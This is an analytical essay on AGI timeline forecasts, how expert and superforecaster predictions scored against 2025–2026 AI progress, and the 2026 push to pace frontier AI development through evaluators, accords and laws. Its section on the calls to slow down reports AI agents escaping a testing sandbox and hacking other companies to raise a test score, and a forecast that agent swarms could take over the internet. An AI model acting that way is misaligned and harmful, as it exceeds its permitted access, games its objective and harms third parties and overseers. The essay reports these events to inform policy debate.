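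Most of the six methods rest on data from Anthropic, so their dates are not independent. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, or METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. Davidson's model also assumes that the feedback loop exists.

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, at 35–65% before 2028. TED-AI is a more demanding milestone and much more relevant to the five-year claim, because it concerns the economy and not just a few laboratories.

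### Responsive or unstable?

Kokotajlo can show that he is following evidence, because he wrote down in December 2025 what would change his mind. He said he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends held their pace or sped up, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He thought the benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two. Instead, time horizons kept growing fast, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, so he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would. The group has also moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons each time, including embarrassing ones like the bug.

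The November figure is harder to defend. A chance below 4% means odds of at least 24 to 1 against. If that had been Kokotajlo's whole view, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely to appear if AI speeds up progress by 1.7x as if it doesn't, to make the two possibilities equally probable. METR's researchers may have seen evidence that strong, but Anthropic removed much of it from the public version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thinks the report "is missing too much".

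In their defense, the forecasters had always said the model might be wrong, so their real odds were presumably less extreme than 24 to 1, and they used other evidence besides METR's. But a forecaster who distrusts the model should also be wary of a date based on only the few simulations that fit. The group looked for the reason the model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion. Until it finds that reason, it can't know whether those simulations are right about 2027 or matched one number by luck.

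Zvi, who also expects fast progress, thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecast months earlier, and asks whether it really depends so much on a few points on Anthropic's graph. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

The instability of these forecasts matters less for policy if the question is broad, such as whether AGI will probably arrive by December 2031, the end of the five-year window. From August 2021 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed between 2027 and December 2030, so none of his revisions changed his answer. Lifland's answer did change, because his median was 2060 in 2021, briefly fell to 2031, and was 2035 in January 2026.

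The gap between the two men's forecasts is more informative than either man's latest date. In January 2026 they shared a model and data and had talked for years, yet their AGI medians were still four years apart, one before the end of 2031 and one after. The model can't tell a government which year transformative AI will arrive, but even its slowest version gave a serious chance of it within the next few years. In December 2025, when Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, he still gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027.

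The November forecast should be testable unusually soon. If AI's help is compounding as the model's surviving simulations imply, its contribution at Anthropic should be well above 1.7x by the summer of 2027. If a second investigation found it still at 1.7x then, with no slowdown to explain the result, that would be strong evidence that the group had moved its forecast too far.

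## Expert surveys and forecasting panels, and how they have scored

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who already expected fast progress when they built their model. Surveys and panels collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, and most of those dates are later. Some participants also forecast what AI would achieve in 2025 and 2026, so we can check how well they judged the pace of AI progress.

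### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The bigger problem is that everyone answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

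The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated when AGI would arrive for the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

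Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, whose two main AGI questions each have 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Who | When | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
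| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines that can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Spring 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Spring 2026 | Same as for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
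| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A "general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of mental work as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

The Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so their overall chance by 2050 is about 40% and their unconditional median is later. An AI could also meet the definition years before most of the panel agreed that it did.

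The simple formula for turning a median into a near-term chance assumes the same chance every year, and it fits AI researchers' own answers well. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. From the 2047 median, the formula gives 11% by 2027. For the newer median of 2042, it gives a little over one in six for the five years to December 2031. For the Institute's experts, it gives about one in nine, after allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century.

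AI researchers' forecasts have moved a lot. AI Impacts' median was 2061 in 2016 and still about 2060 in 2022, but then it came forward by about 18 years in two surveys. Some of that could be due to a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed 2016 participants in 2019 and found that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could easily be chance. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had moved their dates earlier in recent years, but that none of the forecasts were reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out.

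### How wording changes the answers

Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' date for tasks is 2042 and their date for occupations is 2098, 56 years later, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. The same thing happened in earlier surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the 2023 gap at more than 69 years. In 2016, respondents to the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation of labour 122 years away. One guess is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a teacher and think of obstacles that "task" doesn't bring to mind. Quoting only one of the two dates can make the same researchers seem to expect full automation much sooner or much later.

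The definition of AGI matters at least as much. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. In total, 66% think it is here or at most five years away, but they were judging a much easier milestone than the Institute's. A system could do a wide range of mental work well and still be worse than a good professional in dozens of occupations.

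The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel shows how easily readers can misinterpret a question. In 2025 the Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would have answered 25%. The Institute changed its wording after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

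The result also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year in which the chance reaches a given level and others for the chance by a given year. AI Impacts then had to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers have median arrival dates 5, 20 and 100 years away, and each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival. Their chances of arrival within five years are 50%, 16% and 3%. The middle value is 16%, but the average is 23% because the one very short timeline raises it.

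People also cite survey answers about how AGI will be built as if they were forecasts of when it will arrive. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence that AGI needs more than bigger models, but someone who holds that view may still expect AGI soon because they expect a new idea soon. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said it exists or is at most five years away, so at least 19 researchers gave both answers.

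### How past forecasts scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own. Epoch AI separately scored a survey about progress during 2025, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

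FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Forecast | For | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 40% (2025 survey) | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score of 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
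| 80% time horizon of three hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (domain experts) | 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet verified |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

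Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures mostly support his ranking. The olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The Institute (2025) called the olympiad result even more surprising than others it had scored. Domain experts had given it nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did, though both groups thought it very unlikely. The Institute also judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

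"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Respondents to the 2025 survey were right about FrontierMath and basically right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Their clear misses on benchmarks were too low, by 12.6 percentage points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and by 20 points on Cybench, a hacking test.

Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores from about 40% to 94% may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, and a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. The corrections can't explain most of the improvement in AI's mathematical ability, but they make it a little uncertain how far off Todd's forecast was.

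Todd may prove too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than double the July figure. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Claimed and verified mathematics

The forecasts about maths look the worst, but the most dramatic ones are the hardest to score. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous maths problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem of that sort in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

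Todd says only that AI "seems to have" solved it, and notes that validation could take several years. He is less careful when he writes that AI had solved hundreds more important problems by October, because he states OpenAI's claim as fact. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The evidence for the olympiad gold is stronger, because the contest has a marking scheme and the 2025 problems were new. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42.

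The 2054 forecast will probably look far too late, but nobody can mark it wrong yet. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

The Institute's panel expected much faster progress than the AI researchers did. Its 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That puts their median before 2040, at least 14 years earlier than the survey's. Some of the difference must come from the wording, because helping is easier than solving. Todd's review would have been fairer to forecasters if it had mentioned this.

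Smaller maths forecasts can be just as hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top maths journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, she decided that she had clearly been wrong. When she checked the prediction for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the answer more ambiguous.

### Forecasts that came too early

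Optimistic forecasts did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which by September had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei had said AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

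One in five is a poor score, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also scores a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Musk's forecast was wrong. Amodei's was wrong for programmers in general, but AI did reach about that share of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Altman's is hard to score because he didn't say how many agents, doing how much work, would count.

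Todd scores company leaders by how late they were. He reckons that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. It isn't clear how to apply this to longer forecasts. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. If leaders tend to be up to a year late, that means late 2028 to late 2030, inside the five-year window. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, the range extends to late 2035. Todd's evidence comes from short forecasts, which fit both rules.

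Some predictions are too vague to score. The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the industry, includes a prediction of "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. About a fifth of the Cybernews researchers would already mark it correct, but it would almost certainly fail under the strict definition Hassabis used in January.

### Do the misses mean that AGI dates are too late?

Many people infer that because the panels underestimated AI progress, AGI will come sooner than the panels think. This is a reasonable first guess, since someone who underestimates a car's speed will probably also expect it to arrive later than it does.

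Forecasters with earlier AGI dates have predicted benchmark scores better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 forecasters had a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, and that they were about right on benchmark scores. But people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect high scores, so they would look accurate whenever scores rose quickly. Their accuracy doesn't show that high scores lead to AGI. The 2025 forecasters also overestimated public attention to AI.

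Maths better supports the inference. One sceptical mathematician on the Institute's panel argued that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. If OpenAI's claims hold up, good results on the easier kind of problem did predict success on the harder kind, which came much sooner than either of them expected. Anyone who dismisses benchmarks should have thought this unlikely. This evidence has the same limitation as time horizons, because a computer can check maths far more easily than most professional work.

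One reason to doubt the inference is that the misses are less independent than they look in a table. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Anyone who did that would have forecast too little progress in maths, programming and time horizons at once, so those misses are closer to a single mistake.

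The Institute's experts may also have corrected the mistake already. They gave their 2050 median in the spring of 2026, after the olympiad gold and FrontierMath's rise to 40%, so moving their date earlier because of those results would count the same evidence twice. AI Impacts' respondents gave their 2042 median in December 2024, before those results, so their date is probably too late by their own standards.

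If forecasters made the three-hour time-horizon forecast between August and December 2025, they expected it to take 12 to 16 months. It took four to eight, so progress was two or three times as fast as they expected. If progress towards AGI were also faster by that factor, the experts' median would move from 2050 to roughly 2034 to 2038. To bring it inside the five-year window, progress would have to be more than four times as fast as they expect. Some of the maths forecasts were off by that much or more. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% about 13 months after he made the forecast. The AI researchers expected a famous open problem to take about 29 years, and OpenAI claimed a solution in under two, though nobody has verified it yet.

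Faster progress would still raise the chance of early arrival. If we keep the constant yearly chance and the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the experts' probability for the next five years rises from about 11% to 20% if progress is twice as fast as they expect, and to 28% if it is three times as fast. Those are large increases for anyone planning for the risk, but AGI within five years would still be much less likely than not.

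The calculation assumes that progress on benchmarks is progress toward AGI, which is the point in dispute. A forecaster may have been wrong about FrontierMath but right that a high score is weak evidence that AI can run a hospital. Seeing a 94% score with no visible effect on GDP, that forecaster might sensibly conclude that the test was easier than it looked and that AGI needn't be any closer. A wrong forecast about jobs or the economy would count against them, but the cautious forecasters have done better than Altman on those questions.

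Economic forecasts for 2030 are modest even when people assume fast AI progress. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study that put three scenarios to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. All four groups expected moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. In the rapid scenario, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year, a rate the US reached in the late 1990s. Klement thinks these insiders were partly promoting their own business, though they may also know more about what is coming. Nobody can check the forecasts yet because they run to 2030.

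Superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle the matter either, because they earned it mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on AGI. A simple trend line has done well at least once where their judgement did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI's own forecasting accuracy and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The Institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this has probably happened, though the margins of error overlap a lot. Trend lines have also failed. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved no, though AI reached that level within nine months after the deadline.

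## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on what to do beforehand. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, several American lawmakers and the head of Anthropic all called for slower AI development, or at least for the means to slow it. They relied on AGI forecasts less than one might expect, largely because of an event in July.

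On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Some later coverage misreported the incident, including Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, which describes a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

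### The employees' letter

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The "frontier" is the most capable AI at a given time. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, which is a few sentences long. The statement says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. It adds that society may need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

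The main missing tool is a way to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

The letter gives no date, and someone who expects AGI around 2045 but sees a small chance of automated AI research by 2028 could sign it without contradiction. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another signatory, Jason Wolfe, called the work urgent because many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. That forecast is a reason to start this year rather than next, but Ball's argument for having a plan doesn't depend on it.

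It's harder to say how widely AI researchers share the signatories' view. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as of 28 July, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. By a rough count that Zvi quotes, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Many of the others may have agreed without signing, or never seen the letter. But several research leaders signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

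Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the letter is too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately. This argument doesn't depend on a date either. But it leaves out the difficulty that led to the letter, which is that no single government can halt frontier AI development the way a city can close a bridge.

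### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he doesn't want them to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while recognising that compliance is hard to check.

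Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it now helps to build its successors. He offered little outside evidence for this, though METR's November assessment of Anthropic later supported much of it. The second is the July attack. He accepts that it hurt nobody and did little damage, but worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

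That forecast ends in September 2027, so readers can soon check it. It could also come true with AI that is far from transformative, since agents that are excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else could build a botnet. But it depends on the next agents behaving about as badly as July's. If companies fix that behavior, there may be no botnet even if Amodei is right about how capable the agents become.

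His case for slowing down now also depends on timing. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for people to learn much about the dangers from them, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical level could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a slowdown in 2026 would be premature if critical AI were 15 years away and worked very differently. The evaluators would still be useful, because they could catch incidents like the July attack regardless of when AGI arrives.

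### What had happened and what people predicted

Other warnings varied in how much they relied on events and how much on forecasts. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of recent models a "warning shot" and urged the companies to slow down together. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* mentions a much more dramatic warning from Anthropic researchers a few days before the essay.

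| Who | What had already happened | What was still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Competition kept companies and countries from slowing down alone | AI may improve faster than people can control it (no date) |
| State lawmakers | AI models had behaved in alarming ways | The rush to build more capable AI may end in catastrophe (no date) |
| Amodei | The July attack, and AI's growing help with AI research | Similar agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months |
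| Anthropic researchers | No event mentioned in Mint's account | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |

Only the researchers' warning is close to "we don't have five years", because it is about this decade, which ends within the five-year window. But the warning is about what could happen, so someone who thinks the chance is 3% could agree with it.

The July attack is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes break into other people's computers without being asked, and that a leading company can fail to stop them, but it is poor evidence of when AI will be able to do something far worse. Opponents can also say that OpenAI just needed to secure its testing environment better. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That makes it harder to blame one careless company, though the whole industry may have been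 careless. Whether the hacks came from negligence or from technology that nobody can control matters a lot for this dispute, because companies could fix negligence without slowing AI development. Alberto says the cause doesn't matter in his newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### The opponents

Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." This argument depends on a forecast, as Amodei's does, although the two views are usually taken as opposites. If AI spreads over several decades, as electricity did, a country that loses a year probably loses some sales. A lost year could decide the contest only if AI will soon be extremely powerful, and in that case losing control of it would also be extremely dangerous. Trump's argument therefore gives little support to people who think AGI is far away.

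The disagreement is more about China. Amodei thinks the US can slow down if it also holds China back. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and stronger protection against the theft of AI models. These measures answer Trump's objection but make a deal with China harder. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. China would have little reason to accept a slowdown designed to keep it in second place, unless it feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does.

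Others prefer to leave safety to the companies. When the White House announced a voluntary agreement with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, welcomed the agreement's internal controls and audits, writing that they should make people more confident that AI will work as intended. His post, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), didn't mention the speed of development. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, signed the agreement too.

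This approach can improve safety inside each company, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race, but each would gain customers by racing while the other went slowly. Each then has a reason to race whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. A binding agreement could solve this, but laws against cartels make it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei therefore says that some kinds of coordination will need the government's support. Without it, companies may be unable to agree on a pace.

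The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson objects to the whole subject. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (Bryson, 2026), she wrote in September that AI would not take off in the next six months, but that the US would certainly hold congressional elections. She thinks climate change, extreme inequality and weak governments are the urgent problems, and that talk of an intelligence explosion helps the AI industry. She was particularly angry that Britain spends £100 million a year on its AI Security Institute, which she describes as paying for industry lobbyists.

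Bryson is right that attention is limited, and a minister who spends the autumn on superintelligence has less time for wages or housing. But her forecast covers only six months, so even if it is correct, it doesn't rule out transformative AI in the rest of the five years. The July attack is also hard to class as either a present harm or an imaginary future one. Outside evaluators and a duty to report incidents would help with the kind of hacking that has already happened, even if AI never improves itself.

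### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and some readers called it marketing. Investors can also take a warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet as a sign of how powerful the product is. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up, and a limit on the speed of progress could help them keep their lead.

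The accusation predates the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to get regulation that suited the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. That seems likely, but people can be sincere about a policy that also makes them money. For example, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't sign a July letter supporting "open-weights" models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. This might reduce misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations.

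A serious slowdown would cost Anthropic a lot, however, because it needs growing revenue to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly, and a slowdown would make it harder for Meta to catch the leaders. Elon Musk answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", yet his company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

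These interests are a good reason to trust the reports of events more than the forecasts. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The 6-to-12-month forecast comes from someone with a large stake in how people react to it, and he didn't publish a supporting calculation.

### What had changed by December 2026

Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. In October, six METR employees started work at Anthropic with company computers and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier asked for much more control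 over what evaluators could publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the access but thinks it is less than an employee gets.

The voluntary agreement that Zuckerberg praised is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the other signatories. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and there is no common way of testing. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

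It did lead to some deadlines. After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. The government's new "Super Intelligence Force" had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at about the same time.

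Progress with China has been more modest. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline on which the US and China can report AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi notes that the point about authoritarian states is an objection to a unilateral pause, and asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

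Anthropic also slowed down slightly on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This is some evidence that a company can use extra time well, although the count is Anthropic's own, and fixing security flaws may do little to make an AI's goals safer. It also shows that one company can make a short delay despite competition.

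The other change is a 14-day waiting period after training a new frontier model, during which Anthropic won't use the model to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry but describes Anthropic's version as an experiment that the company may extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

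The delay is even shorter than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets progress back by

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

A 14-day wait delays research by little more than one day if each model makes research 10% faster than the last, but by nearly 13 days if a new model makes it ten times as fast. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Over that span, 14-day waits could delay progress by at most 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days by at most 12 to 18 months.

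Amodei's recommended wait could therefore add roughly the year he wanted, but only if each new model hugely speeds up research. If each model speeds it up by 10%, even 90-day waits would add just seven weeks over the six generations. The rule would mainly slow progress once AI does most of the research, and would barely delay that point.

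## How much evidence urgent policy needs

Amodei's speed limit on AI would need a law, and AI laws have been slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in August 2026. If a government proposed a law in December 2026 and took equally long, enforcement would start in spring 2032, a few months after the five years end.

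### From proposal to enforcement

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until a year after that. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to test them, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

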